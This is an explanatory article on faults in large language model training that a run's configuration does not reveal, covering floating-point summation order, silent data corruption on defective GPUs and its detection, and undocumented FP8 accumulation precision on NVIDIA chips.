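# Low-level faults that the configuration of a large training run does not show

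## What a training configuration fixes and what it leaves open

Training a large language model means adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts text well. Engineers describe a training run by its configuration: the model's architecture, the data, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights), the learning rate (how large those changes are), the number formats, and the parallel layout (how the work is divided among the GPUs). The training stack is everything that carries out the configuration, from the training code and its software framework down through the compiler, the kernels (programs that each run one operation on a GPU), the communication library and the drivers to the chips. Engineers mostly reason about a run from its configuration. This usually works, but sometimes a run fails for a reason in the stack that the configuration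 does not show.

The company Gensyn met such a failure while training OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that the gradients began to grow slowly after about 116 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A gradient lists, for every weight, how strongly a small change in that weight would change the model's error, and slow, steady growth is a bad sign. The team had followed another group's published advice on stability. The cause was a kernel that computes gradients for attention, the part of the model in which each token draws on earlier tokens. The kernel's 8-bit version returned zero for the gradients of the queries, one of attention's three inputs, and a scaling parameter next to the queries grew steadily in compensation. The team fixed the fault by adding a scale factor to the gradient kernels, which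 suggests that the true values had been too small for the 8-bit format and had been rounded to zero. The configuration correctly specified 8-bit arithmetic, but it did not show that the kernel was returning zeros.

### One training step

A training run repeats the same step many times. OPEN-1B, for example, took 80,957 steps, at about 28 seconds each for most of the run.

First the data loader supplies a batch, here 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 4.7 million tokens in all. This is too much to fit in the GPUs' memory at once, so the training code splits it into 288 micro-batches, six for each of 48 GPUs. Each GPU then does a forward pass, which sends a micro-batch through the model's layers. Several levels of software share this work. The training code, usually in Python, defines the layers, and a framework such as PyTorch turns each line into operations. A compiler may fuse several operations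 into one. Kernels do the arithmetic, and many of them come from vendor libraries, such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS for matrix products. The runtime and driver queue the kernels on the GPU.

At the end of the forward pass stands a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the average, over all N tokens in the batch, of how badly the model predicted the token that actually came:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(actual next token)

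In the backward pass, the framework goes through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient of this loss. It generally uses different kernels from the forward pass, so a model can produce correct outputs while learning from wrong gradients. The zeros in OPEN-1B were wrong gradients of this kind, and checking only the model's predictions would have missed the faulty kernel.

The GPUs then have to combine their results. In the simplest arrangement, each GPU holds a copy of the model, and the GPUs sum their gradients at the end of every step. Narayanan's *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters* calls this data parallelism. A communication library, normally NCCL on NVIDIA hardware, combines the gradients across GPUs. OPEN-1B sums gradients at three levels: across six micro-batches on each GPU, eight GPUs in each machine, and six machines. Models too large for one GPU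 must also be split, for instance by tensor parallelism, which divides individual layers across GPUs and adds communication within each step.

The optimizer comes last and changes the weights. The common choice is AdamW, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square, and compares the two to set the size of the change. Number formats matter a good deal here. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, Hugging Face's free book on training with many GPUs, describes today's default as a 16-bit format for most of the computation and a 32-bit copy of the weights for the updates.

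A fault can enter at any of these points. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) draws on experience with large runs at ByteDance and lists mistakes in user code, wrong partitioning of the model, races between data transfers and computation, stale communication buffers, faulty kernels and failing chips. A data loader can also introduce a fault by delivering the wrong batch in a valid form.

### Rounding, and the order of a sum

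GPUs compute with floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation in which each number has a sign, a string of significant digits, and an exponent that places the point. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) describes the 16-bit format BF16, which uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the digits. The leading digit of a normal binary number is always 1 and doesn't need to be stored, so BF16 has eight significant bits. It covers the same range as the 32-bit format FP32, but with much less precision.

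Eight significant bits can hold every whole number up to 256. Between 256 and 512 they can hold only the even ones. The sum 256 + 1 therefore has no exact BF16 value; it lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last stored bit is 0, which is 256. Now add 1 twice, in two different orders:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Floating-point addition, unlike exact addition, is not associative, so how the numbers are grouped can change the total, sometimes greatly. If a program adds 1,024 ones in BF16 one after another, the total sticks at 256. If it adds them in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, it gets 1,024.

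Real systems reduce this problem by keeping long sums in FP32, as OPEN-1B did when it combined gradients. FP32 has 24 significant bits, so the running count of ones doesn't stick until 16,777,216. The last few bits of a sum still depend on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines about why served models give varying answers, describes a program that repeatedly shuffles and adds eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Over 10,000 repetitions, it gets 102 different totals, all close to zero.

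A configuration may specify BF16 and FP32, but it does not specify the order of additions in the many sums a training step contains, which occur in every matrix product, every normalization, the loss and the pooling of gradients. Inside a kernel, the programmer determines the order by cutting the work into tiles and spreading it over the GPU's cores. A library often chooses which kernel runs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that cuBLAS picks among many kernels according to the GPU's architecture and the shape of the matrices. It adds that the matrix units of NVIDIA's chips add up their partial results in ways that differ from one generation to the next and that the company does not officially document. Between GPUs, the communication library fixes the order when it arranges the machines in a ring or a tree.

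When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times, it got identical bits each time, contrary to the common belief that GPUs are simply random in this respect. A different batch size, GPU or PyTorch version can, however, change the order of summation. Nondeterminism in the strict sense, where the same program gives different bits on the same input, typically comes from an atomic add. This instruction lets many cores add to one total, each as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on which cores are fastest. Thinking Machines found that the forward pass of a language model usually contains no atomic adds. Among common language model operations, only the backward pass of FlashAttention, the standard fast method for computing attention, becomes much slower without them. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) adds another source, autotuning, in which a framework selects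 among algorithms automatically and may choose a different one from one execution to the next.

Donaghy and colleagues list more reasons two machines can get different results from the same formula. A chip can compute a × b + c in one instruction that rounds once or in two that round twice, and the compiler often chooses which. Some processors, but not all, treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero. The same random seed gives different random numbers on different hardware. A configuration does state the number of GPUs, but not that, with conventional data loaders, changing this number also changes the order in which the model receives its data.

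Small differences can grow during training because each step starts from the weights left by the last one. Summers and Dinneen, whose result is cited in *Reproducible by Seed?*, changed a single bit in a model's initial weights and ended up with a vastly different final model. A different model need not be worse, though. Models trained on two types of GPU can reach similar accuracy while giving very different individual predictions, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). So most variation in the last bits is harmless, and engineers tolerate it, partly because preventing it can make training much slower. Gensyn fixed every order of summation in OPEN-1B so that outsiders could recompute any step exactly, which made the run about five times slower than ordinary PyTorch on the same machines. But engineers who tolerate this variation may mistake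 a real fault for it, because the two can look the same.

### What engineers watch

During a run engineers mainly watch two numbers per step. One is the loss. The other is the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, which for a gradient with entries g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on is

‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + g₃² + …)

Training teams also evaluate the model from time to time on held-out text and benchmark questions. Rules tied to the numbers they monitor give some automatic protection. The OPEN-1B run scaled down any gradient with a norm above 1 and skipped five updates whenever the norm passed 5, which happened twice.

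The loss and the gradient norm each combine many values, which dilutes a local error. OPEN-1B's gradient norm was typically 0.128 over 1.61 billion entries, so an average entry was about 0.000003. If a faulty kernel puts 0.001 where a zero belongs, that entry is about 300 times the average size, but the norm rises by only 0.003 per cent. By comparison, the norm was above 0.226 on one healthy step in twenty. The loss is an average over 4.7 million tokens, so even a huge error of 10 in the loss of one token moves it by only 0.000002.

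In one ByteDance run, a faulty kernel corrupted a few values on one GPU. Zhou and colleagues later compared the run with a correct one. At the first step where the two runs differed, the gap in the loss was 0.00001, on a loss above 4, and the gap in the gradient norm was even smaller. Neither gap would have been visible on a chart, and neither could have been measured without the correct run.

The same totals also raise false alarms. OPEN-1B's training loss rose from 2.56 to 2.66 between 150 and 250 billion tokens, which looks like a fault. The team attributes the rise to the changing mix of documents, and the loss on a fixed set of held-out text kept falling throughout. Evaluation scores can also hide differences, since two models with equal scores can differ on many individual answers.

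The fault in OPEN-1B's attention kernel did show up in the gradient norm, but as a drift that did not show where the fault was. Donaghy and colleagues date the start of that drift, but the zeros that caused it may have appeared earlier.

### When a cause is invisible in the configuration

A fault is invisible at the configuration level if someone who knew the whole configuration, and how training works in general, still could not have predicted it. Predicting a run's outcome here means predicting whether it trains properly, not predicting every bit, which would be impossible for nearly every run. Such faults show up in three patterns.

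The same configuration and code can give different outcomes on different executions. One cause is a race condition, where the result depends on which of several concurrent operations finishes first, and that varies. Another is a defective chip, because the next execution may put the work on other chips. Zhou and colleagues describe 20 faults from ByteDance's production runs, including examples of both causes. In one case, a conversion of number formats raced with other work on the same GPU. In another, an operation flipped a single bit, but only on some accelerators.

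The same configuration can also produce different outcomes when the underlying stack changes. One ByteDance team saw its loss drift on a particular type of machine, where the communication library summed gradients along a different tree. Another had a fused attention kernel that worked only on data stored contiguously in memory. After a minor schedule change, the kernel began to produce wrong results, and engineers took five days to find the cause.

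In the remaining pattern, the run fails the same way every time, but the cause still lies below anything the configuration names. Users of a small GPT-2 model had reported for over two years that its training blew up after several thousand steps when they combined BF16 with FlashAttention. Qiu and Yao recorded the exact batches from a failed run, replayed them in all their later experiments, and traced the failure to the rounding of certain sums inside attention. OPEN-1B's missing gradients seem to fit this pattern too.

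Users can sometimes predict this last kind of fault from the configuration, but only for combinations that somebody has already tried. Once users had watched the GPT-2 run fail a few times, they could predict the next failure from the configuration alone, and they had workarounds (ordinary attention or FP32) long before anyone had an explanation. But a list of known failures gives no reason to expect that a different model, or a slightly different kernel, will be safe.

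Not every strange numerical failure qualifies, either. OPEN-1B had a second one, in which the gradients in its first block became enormous after about 2,000 steps. The team changed the attention kernel, the order of summation, the data sampler and the learning rate in turn, but the problem remained. The cause was a setting in the configuration that let the optimizer learn the spacing of the 8-bit grid along with the weights, a method normally confined to short fine-tuning runs. Over a long run, the spacing drifted until it was wider than the weights. Nobody seems to have published this failure before, but someone who thought hard about how AdamW sizes its updates could in principle have predicted it from the configuration.

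The boundary between what a configuration fixes and what it leaves open can also move. Zhou and colleagues handled the problem of summation trees by treating two different trees as two different configurations. Anyone can do the same with any fault by adding the missing fact to the description, such as the library version, the order of additions, the rounding of one intermediate result or the serial number of a chip. Each addition makes the description finer, but also longer, harder to check and less likely to apply to another machine. The grain of a description is how finely it distinguishes the states of the stack. An engineer who wants to replace one kernel with a faster one for the same formula has to choose a grain, knowingly or not, when she decides which facts she needs to predict what the change will do.

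## GPUs that return wrong answers without an error

A defective GPU can multiply two numbers, return the wrong product and keep running, with no error message and nothing unusual in its logs. Engineers call this silent data corruption (SDC). They can look up the library version and the order of additions, but they have hardly any way to check whether every chip in the cluster still calculates correctly. In July 2026, two groups at ByteDance, working with Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, published the largest collections of SDC cases so far from language model training.

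### How often it happens

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a program that checks the arithmetic of a training run during the run. Over 35 million GPU-hours of ByteDance's own training, AEGIS caught 18 incidents of silent data corruption (SDC) on 13 GPUs. Only three visibly disturbed training, for instance by turning the loss into NaN ("not a number", the value floating-point hardware returns for an undefined result such as ∞ − ∞). Engineers watching the usual charts would have missed the other 15.

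That makes one incident per 1.94 million GPU-hours. At this rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs has an incident about every eight days and a visible one about every seven weeks. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second, which Lei and colleagues attribute to the removal of bad GPUs. The overall rate is a lower bound because AEGIS checks only a sample of the matrix products, to save time, and doesn't cover every part of the model. The team later found one more faulty GPU whose errors fell in a part that AEGIS doesn't cover.

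*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two older reports with similar figures. Google estimated that silent data corruption (SDC) affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to SDC during 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs, or at least one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Meta counted only corruption that stopped the job, so the closest comparison is with ByteDance's three visible incidents, which amount to one per 12 million GPU-hours. The difference means little because the rates are based on only six and three events, from different fleets with different screening. Google trained on its own TPU chips rather than GPUs, so the problem is not limited to one vendor's hardware.

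*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the other ByteDance group, examined 23 defective GPUs from the company's production cluster. Ten had failed offline tests that used real training workloads, and 13 were found during training jobs. A quarter of the faults appeared in testing before the GPU went into service, another quarter in its first two months, 10 per cent by the sixth month, and 40 per cent only after about a year. The vendor's analysis suggests that electrical stress from sustained computation wears the circuits, so that their resistance drifts and they start to make arithmetic errors. The errors usually become more frequent after that. Passing a test at delivery is therefore weak evidence that a GPU will still compute correctly a year later.

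A faulty GPU may return wrong results only rarely. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the workloads that had triggered the alarm, some GPUs produced a wrong result every time and others in only one in a hundred million replays. In one case, engineers started ten runs on the same cluster from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's state. Runs 1 and 2 had similar loss spikes, and runs 3 and 4 went smoothly. Runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 also had spikes, but at completely different steps. A bug in the code would normally cause spikes at the same step each time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware. They took the affected machines offline and confirmed that a GPU was defective.

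Other cases look exactly like software bugs. In one job, the corruption hit a line of code that takes token numbers modulo the vocabulary size, which on working hardware always gives a number within the vocabulary. This time it gave a number outside it, and the program crashed a few lines later when it tried to look up the token. The error message therefore pointed to correct code. According to Zheng and colleagues, engineers at ByteDance often spent days or weeks investigating such failures and considered the hardware only when they had run out of software explanations.

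### One bad unit, and only for some numbers

Most of a faulty GPU still works correctly. On one of the machines that AEGIS flagged, Lei and colleagues compared the output of a matrix product with the correct result and found errors at regular intervals, mostly in runs of four neighbouring values. They then added an instruction to record which execution unit, one of the many identical blocks on the chip, had computed each value. Every wrong value came from unit 94, which contains ordinary vector cores and a matrix core that multiplies small blocks of numbers at once. The vector cores produced the right answer from the same inputs, so the defect was in that unit's matrix circuitry.

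Another GPU computed one product 920,000 times. The correct answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned almost zero, a large positive number, or infinity. Lei and colleagues scaled the input matrices and found that errors occurred only in certain numerical ranges. They also trained nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, on this GPU 50 times with identical settings, and the loss was abnormal in one run. Zheng and colleagues tested three GPUs with different input ranges. One also made errors only in certain ranges, while the other two got FP32 products wrong across all the ranges.

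The number format also affects whether a defect shows, but the direction varies between chips. Zheng and colleagues tested six formats on four GPUs that computed matrix products incorrectly. All four handled the 16-bit formats BF16 and FP16 correctly on their matrix cores and failed in FP32 or FP64 on their ordinary cores. They suggest that high-precision circuits are larger and so have more parts that can break, which is plausible but hard to establish from four chips. Unit 94 had the reverse defect, with BF16 products wrong on the matrix core and right on the vector cores. So changing the number format, an ordinary configuration setting, can expose a defect on one chip and hide one on another.

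The hardware's own monitoring did not reveal which GPUs were defective. Zheng and colleagues found no difference between defective and good GPUs in error registers, performance counters, clock speeds or temperatures. Closer observation can also make the errors less frequent. When the team added code to record intermediate results, the error rate of two GPUs fell, probably because the extra work changed the timing inside the chip.

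The two studies disagree about memory. GPU memory carries error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit and detect two. Zheng and colleagues conclude that memory was not the source of the corruption they saw, because ECC protects it. Lei and colleagues, however, traced one fault to memory. An FP32 value that the GPU had stored during the forward pass came back in the backward pass with one bit changed, and ECC did not react. They suspect that ECC itself had failed. On another GPU, the vendor's diagnostic tool had reported a memory fault; the GPU passed every test after a reboot but corrupted data again a month later. Such faults may be rare enough for a sample of 23 GPUs to contain none.

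The studies also report very different success rates for standard diagnostics. Lei and colleagues quote an earlier production figure in which the vendor's tests caught about 70 per cent of faulty machines. In their own trial, on eight machines that had already shown SDC, the same kind of test took hours and caught two. Zheng and colleagues give 30 per cent for hardware tools and 20 per cent for GPU-Burn, a popular stress test, apparently out of the 40 defective GPUs found in production by the time they wrote. Much of the difference probably comes from how each sample was selected. The eight machines had all passed strict screening before they entered the cluster, which had already removed the faults that diagnostics find easily. The low figures are therefore the relevant ones for someone about to start a run on screened hardware. A test suite can try only a limited number of kernels and ranges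 of numbers, so it will usually miss a defect that appears only with one particular combination of the two.

### Checking the arithmetic during the run

AEGIS checks the real computation instead. A low-overhead sensor flags suspicious results as they appear, and a slower verifier confirms them later.

For matrix products the sensor uses an old trick. If C = AB, then adding up each row of C must give the same numbers as multiplying A by the row sums of B:

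(AB)1 = A(B1)

where 1 is a column of ones. Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), whose sums are 41 and 93. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these gives 41 and 93 again. If a faulty GPU had returned 23 in place of 22, the first row of C would have summed to 42. The check is cheap because the right-hand side needs only a single column.

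In BF16, rounding makes the two sides of a checksum comparison differ even when there is no fault, and Ma and colleagues found such checksums unreliable in 2025. AEGIS avoids this problem because matrix cores add up their products in FP32 and round to BF16 only at the end, so it can take its sums from the FP32 values before that final rounding. Lei and colleagues injected errors about as large as the difference that rounding usually causes in FP32. The FP32 checksum caught 98 per cent of them, while the BF16 checksum caught none and matched that rate only when the errors were roughly 10,000 times larger.

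Attention forms each token's output as a weighted average of vectors called values, using a function called softmax to make the weights sum to 1. If P is the matrix of weights and dO is the gradient that arrives at attention's output, the gradient for the values is dV = PᵀdO. Each row of P sums to 1, so the column sums of dV must equal those of dO. Comparing these sums checks the calculation of P as well as this product, because an error anywhere in that calculation makes the rows of P sum to something else.

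Another check adds even less overhead, because training already computes some results twice. To save memory, training code discards many intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputes them in the backward pass. If the stack is deterministic, the two versions must match bit for bit. AEGIS compares a short fingerprint of each. This check found 12 of the 18 incidents, partly because it works for any operation, including normalization, and partly because AEGIS ran the checksums only on a sample.

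A bad checksum suggests silent data corruption (SDC) but does not prove it. AEGIS therefore saves the row with the worst checksum, reruns that part of the computation while the GPU is waiting for others, and reports SDC only if the two results are not bit-for-bit identical. The whole process slowed training by 0.86 per cent on jobs of around 10,000 GPUs.

Comparing two executions can reveal that a GPU is inconsistent, but not which answer is correct. If both run on the same GPU, as they do when training recomputes its own intermediate results, a circuit that returned the same wrong bits every time would pass. Lei and colleagues report that all the faults they observed varied between executions, but AEGIS would have had trouble confirming any that did not. A separate warning system partly addresses this limitation by comparing checksum errors across GPUs that hold copies of the same layers.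 Of its 21 warnings, 11 led to GPUs with reproducible faults. Six more came from a single GPU over one month, but no offline tool found a fault in it.

A mismatch in the bits does not prove a hardware fault. One of AEGIS's alarms came from a bug in the training framework that made a kernel write outside its own memory.

### Narrowing the fault down to one GPU

SDCHunter, a system built by Zheng and colleagues, compares different machines, so it can also catch a GPU that is wrong in the same way every time. It starts after a problem such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash, when any of thousands of GPUs could be at fault.

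SDCHunter reloads the last good checkpoint and replays the run on the whole cluster, but with the copies of the model divided into two halves that receive the same data. If every GPU is healthy, the halves produce identical bits. SDCHunter compares only compact hashes of the data that pass between pipeline stages (successive blocks of layers that sit on different GPUs). Where the hashes disagree, one of the two groups of machines that produced them is at fault. If it is unclear which, a third replay on spare machines gives a majority. Engineers remove the faulty group and restart training within an hour, after a replay of fewer than 100 steps.

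The search for the individual GPU then continues offline. SDCHunter replays the bad step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, hashes every intermediate result, and looks for the first mismatch, which identifies the kernel and the GPU that ran it. Hashing every result on the whole cluster would be impractical because, in the team's measurements, checks after every kernel added 684 per cent to the running time. Repeated replays of the same workload then confirm the defect. The repetition matters for the rarest faults, which are unlikely to recur in a short replay.

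Finding a faulty GPU by replay requires the original run to be deterministic, with fixed random seeds, fixed kernels and a fixed order of summation. ByteDance keeps these settings on during production training and, by its own measurement, loses almost no speed. The replay must also use the real model and data. When Zheng and colleagues shrank a job from 128 GPUs to 64, the change in scale altered the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

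SDCHunter has identified 40 defective GPUs. Its reported coverage of real cases is 100 per cent, but this counts only GPUs already confirmed as faulty, many of them by SDCHunter itself, which makes the figure less impressive. It caught 91 per cent of the artificial faults that the team injected.

### Training on broken machines

Even after a faulty GPU is found, it may be unclear how much harm it has already done. Ma and colleagues, from Harvard and Amazon, studied this using 15 machines that had failed a cloud platform's tests because of silent data corruption (SDC). They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, and all the healthy machines produced bit-identical results, so any difference had to come from the defective hardware.

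Errors compound, so the team measured them at three levels. For the finest measurement, they overwrote the faulty machine's results with the correct ones after each attention module and each feed-forward module (the two main parts of a layer), so that an error in one module could not cause errors in the next. Three of the 15 machines made no errors in this test. On the worst machine, 2.9 per cent of the values in the forward pass of attention were wrong, while on another it was fewer than one value in a hundred trillion. Errors came in bursts, with long correct stretches between them. They also varied widely in size, and on one machine the average relative error among the wrong values reached about 10¹³ in the worst case. The measurement may have suppressed some errors, because the constant copying kept the chips less busy. One machine that rarely made errors in this test got its gradients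 wrong at every step in the next one.

In that test, the team let errors propagate through a whole step before restoring the correct weights. They then divided the size of the error in the gradient by the size of the true gradient. The highest ratio on any machine was 5.1 per cent, and it stayed below 2 per cent on 12 of the 15 machines.

Finally, Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate while models trained from scratch. The loss on each of the 15 faulty machines was practically the same as on the healthy one, so an engineer watching only the loss would have noticed nothing. But the weights drifted steadily away from the correct ones. On one machine the drift began only after 450 steps, and then it was quick. The weights drifted at a similar pace on most machines, although some machines made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the corruption only starts the drift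 and that training itself causes the rest, much as a single changed bit in the initial weights can lead to a different final model.

The faulty machines did more harm in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a particular task. The team fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the resulting models scored about as well as those trained on the healthy machine, and their answers differed from those models' answers no more than if the training data had been reshuffled. But on one set, CosmosQA, the loss spiked on three machines. Two of the models recovered. On the third machine, a spike came too close to the end of training for the model to recover, and it scored zero, compared with 91 per cent for the model from the healthy machine.

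These experiments exaggerate the danger in that the entire model ran on a defective machine, whereas one bad GPU in a large cluster contributes a small part of each update. But they could also understate it because the runs were short, and Ma and colleagues point out that spikes from SDC might appear only in longer runs or larger models.

### Which bits matter, and where

Researchers cannot control where a defective chip fails, so two studies from 2026 injected errors deliberately. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped one bit position at a time in the inputs of matrix instructions on a GPU while it trained small Llama-style models. Flips in the sign or mantissa made no measurable difference to the final loss, and only flips in the exponent did harm.

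The arithmetic of BF16 explains this. Flipping a mantissa bit changes a number by at most half its value. Flipping bit j of the exponent, counting from 0, multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ if the bit was 0, and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. The average gradient entry in OPEN-1B was about 0.000003, which BF16 stores with the exponent 01101100. Bit 4 is 0, so flipping it multiplies the entry by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and gives about 0.2. That single entry is larger than the usual norm of the whole gradient (0.128). Flipping bit 7 would give about 10³³.

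*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) bases a defence on this arithmetic. It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which multiplies every gradient by the same factor, and divides the gradients by that factor before the update. The exponent in the example becomes 01111011. Bit 4 is now 1, so a flip makes the entry 65,536 times smaller, which does far less damage than making it larger. A flip in the highest bit is still dangerous, and in a test with very many corrupted values, scaling alone did not prevent infinite results.

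Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors in the forward pass rarely affected the final loss, while errors in the backward pass often did, because they go directly into the gradient and from there into the weights. The gradient norm was usually around 2 but rose as high as 10¹⁹. Most training runs, including OPEN-1B, use clipping, which scales down oversized gradients. Clipping kept most of the runs in the study going, but if the norm is infinite, clipping divides by infinity and sets every gradient to zero. In a large cluster, one GPU could cancel the work of all the others for that step in this way, although Altenbernd and colleagues used only one GPU and did not test this.

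Forward errors are usually mild, but Xia and colleagues found an exception. Attention sets how much weight each earlier token gets by comparing two sets of vectors, the queries and the keys. Errors in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first, yet left the largest deviation at the end of training. Errors in the values and the feed-forward layers caused a conspicuous jump in the loss that faded over the following steps. Softmax turns query and key errors into weights between 0 and 1, so nothing downstream looks abnormally large, but tokens draw on the wrong context and the model learns from that. Ranking these faults by the size of the initial jump in the loss would therefore put them in the wrong order of seriousness.

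Injected errors only imitate real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU for three million simulator-hours. The resulting errors included flips of several bits at once and errors clustered across the threads that a GPU runs in lockstep. The groups of four wrong values from unit 94 look like such a cluster. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits, and Xia and colleagues flipped four random bits in values scattered at random, so neither study reproduces the clustering.

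### Repairing a corrupted step

If the hardware fault is intermittent, the obvious remedy is to repeat the step. Altenbernd and colleagues built a detector that recomputes a step when the size of the weight updates jumps suddenly. They trained models of three sizes for 10,000 steps, with a fault lasting one to five steps about once every hundred steps. The table gives the final loss on held-out text.

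| Model size (weights) | No faults | Faults | Faults, flagged steps recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Recomputation repaired the damage completely, and the detector added only about 1 per cent to the running time. However, the experiment switched the faults off during recomputation, which made repair easier. A real defect could also corrupt the recomputed result, and one that returned the same wrong result each time certainly would.

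The same detector did less well when Xia and colleagues tested it on other models with errors in nearly every step. With ten corrupted values at a time, Llama 3.2-1B ended 0.017 above the fault-free loss without protection and 0.011 above it with the detector. With 100,000 corrupted values, unprotected training broke down altogether, while the detector reduced the gap to 0.005, presumably because it flagged the larger corruption more often. Xia and colleagues were comparing a competitor with their own method, which recomputes all queries and keys whether or not an error is detected, and theirs did much better. But any method that recomputes only flagged steps will leave undetected errors unrepaired.

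### Does training absorb the errors as noise?

Training draws random batches and rounds nearly every number, and models still come out well, so a few wrong products per week may do little harm. Much of the evidence supports this. On the defective machines of Ma and colleagues, the error in the gradient stayed around or below 5 per cent and pre-training reached the same loss. When Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults in one step out of a thousand, the loss after 1,000 steps was indistinguishable from that of a healthy run. In their longer experiment, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. At OPEN-1B's pace of 28 seconds a step, 40 steps take 19 minutes, a short delay for a run that has an incident every eight days.

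But corruption differs from rounding in ways that weaken the argument. Rounding a number to BF16 changes it by at most 0.4 per cent, whereas a flipped exponent bit can change it by a practically unlimited amount. Rounding errors also tend to be spread over the whole computation, while a defective unit repeatedly corrupts the same positions and the same ranges of numbers until somebody removes the GPU. In the cases that AEGIS found, the interval between errors on the same GPU ranged from seconds to days, so a single "incident" can include many corrupted steps. Averages also don't rule out a severe failure in an individual model, such as the one that scored zero.

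*LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults, describes their cumulative effect on training and the final model as largely unexplored. Nobody has trained a frontier-sized model twice, once with a defective GPU and once without, to see whether the difference in the weights matters.

So far, the best-documented burden of these errors is the search for their cause. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a defect shows in the loss only once in 10,000 steps, finding the faulty GPU by ordinary replay takes as much computing as training about three complete models.

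## Eight-bit training and an undocumented limit on precision

A GPU with no defect can also return inaccurate results, and it returns the same ones every time. Two cases from 2024 involved FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format. In one, engineers found that their GPUs added up FP8 products with far less precision than the vendor's description suggested. In the other, an FP8 run trained normally for about 200 billion tokens and then diverged, while the same model trained in BF16 did not.

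Engineers use FP8 because matrix units can in theory multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Its two common versions are E4M3, which has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits and goes up to 448, and E5M2, which has 5 and 2 and goes up to 57,344. Both have a much narrower range than BF16, which goes up to about 3 × 10³⁸. To fit numbers into this range, the training code multiplies each array by a scale factor before converting it and divides by the same factor afterwards. "FP8 training" usually means only that the large matrix products take 8-bit inputs. The optimizer's copy of the weights and the operations more sensitive to rounding error use higher precision.

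### An adder with 14 bits

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of K products, where K, called the inner dimension, is often in the thousands. The chip keeps the running total in an accumulator, which needs more bits than the inputs. NVIDIA wrote on its developer site that the matrix units of its Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H800, support FP8 products with FP16 and FP32 accumulation. A user would reasonably expect FP32 accumulation to keep totals with 24 significant bits.

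The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V3 on H800 GPUs and found that they kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding products in eight-bit matrix multiplication. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a preliminary test on two random matrices with an inner dimension of 4096, in which the largest relative error was nearly 2 per cent. A later paper from the company, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), explains that the matrix unit takes 32 products at a time, shifts them to line up with the largest, keeps 13 bits after the leading bit, and cuts off the rest. The total then goes into a register of the same precision.

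A simplified sum shows why the error grows with K. Suppose every product is 1.125 and the chip adds 32 of them at a time to a 14-bit total. Between 1,024 and 2,048, neighbouring 14-bit numbers are 1/8 apart, so the chip can still add 1.125 exactly. Between 2,048 and 4,096 they are 1/4 apart, and the chip cuts each 1.125 down to 1. Above 16,384 they are at least 2 apart, and the chip cuts each product to 0.

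| Products added (K) | Exact total | 14-bit total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,152 | 1,152 | 0 |
| 2,048 | 2,304 | 2,276 | 1.2% |
| 4,096 | 4,608 | 4,324 | 6.2% |
| 16,384 | 18,432 | 16,388 | 11.1% |

Cutting digits off pushes every term here in the same direction, so the errors add up, whereas rounding to the nearest value would let some of them cancel. This example is harsher than most because real matrices contain negative products, which keep the total smaller. But large K is common in training. For instance, when the GPU computes the gradient of a layer's weights, the sum runs over the tokens, so K grows with the batch.

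To keep the total from getting large, DeepSeek's kernel copies the partial sum out of the matrix unit after every 128 products and adds it to an FP32 total on the GPU's ordinary cores. In the example, 128 products come to 144, which 14 bits hold exactly, and 32 such partial sums add up to the correct 4,608. The copying delays the group of threads that does it, but on the H800 a second group can use the matrix unit in the meantime. According to DeepSeek's report, 128 was the shortest interval that clearly improved precision without slowing training much.

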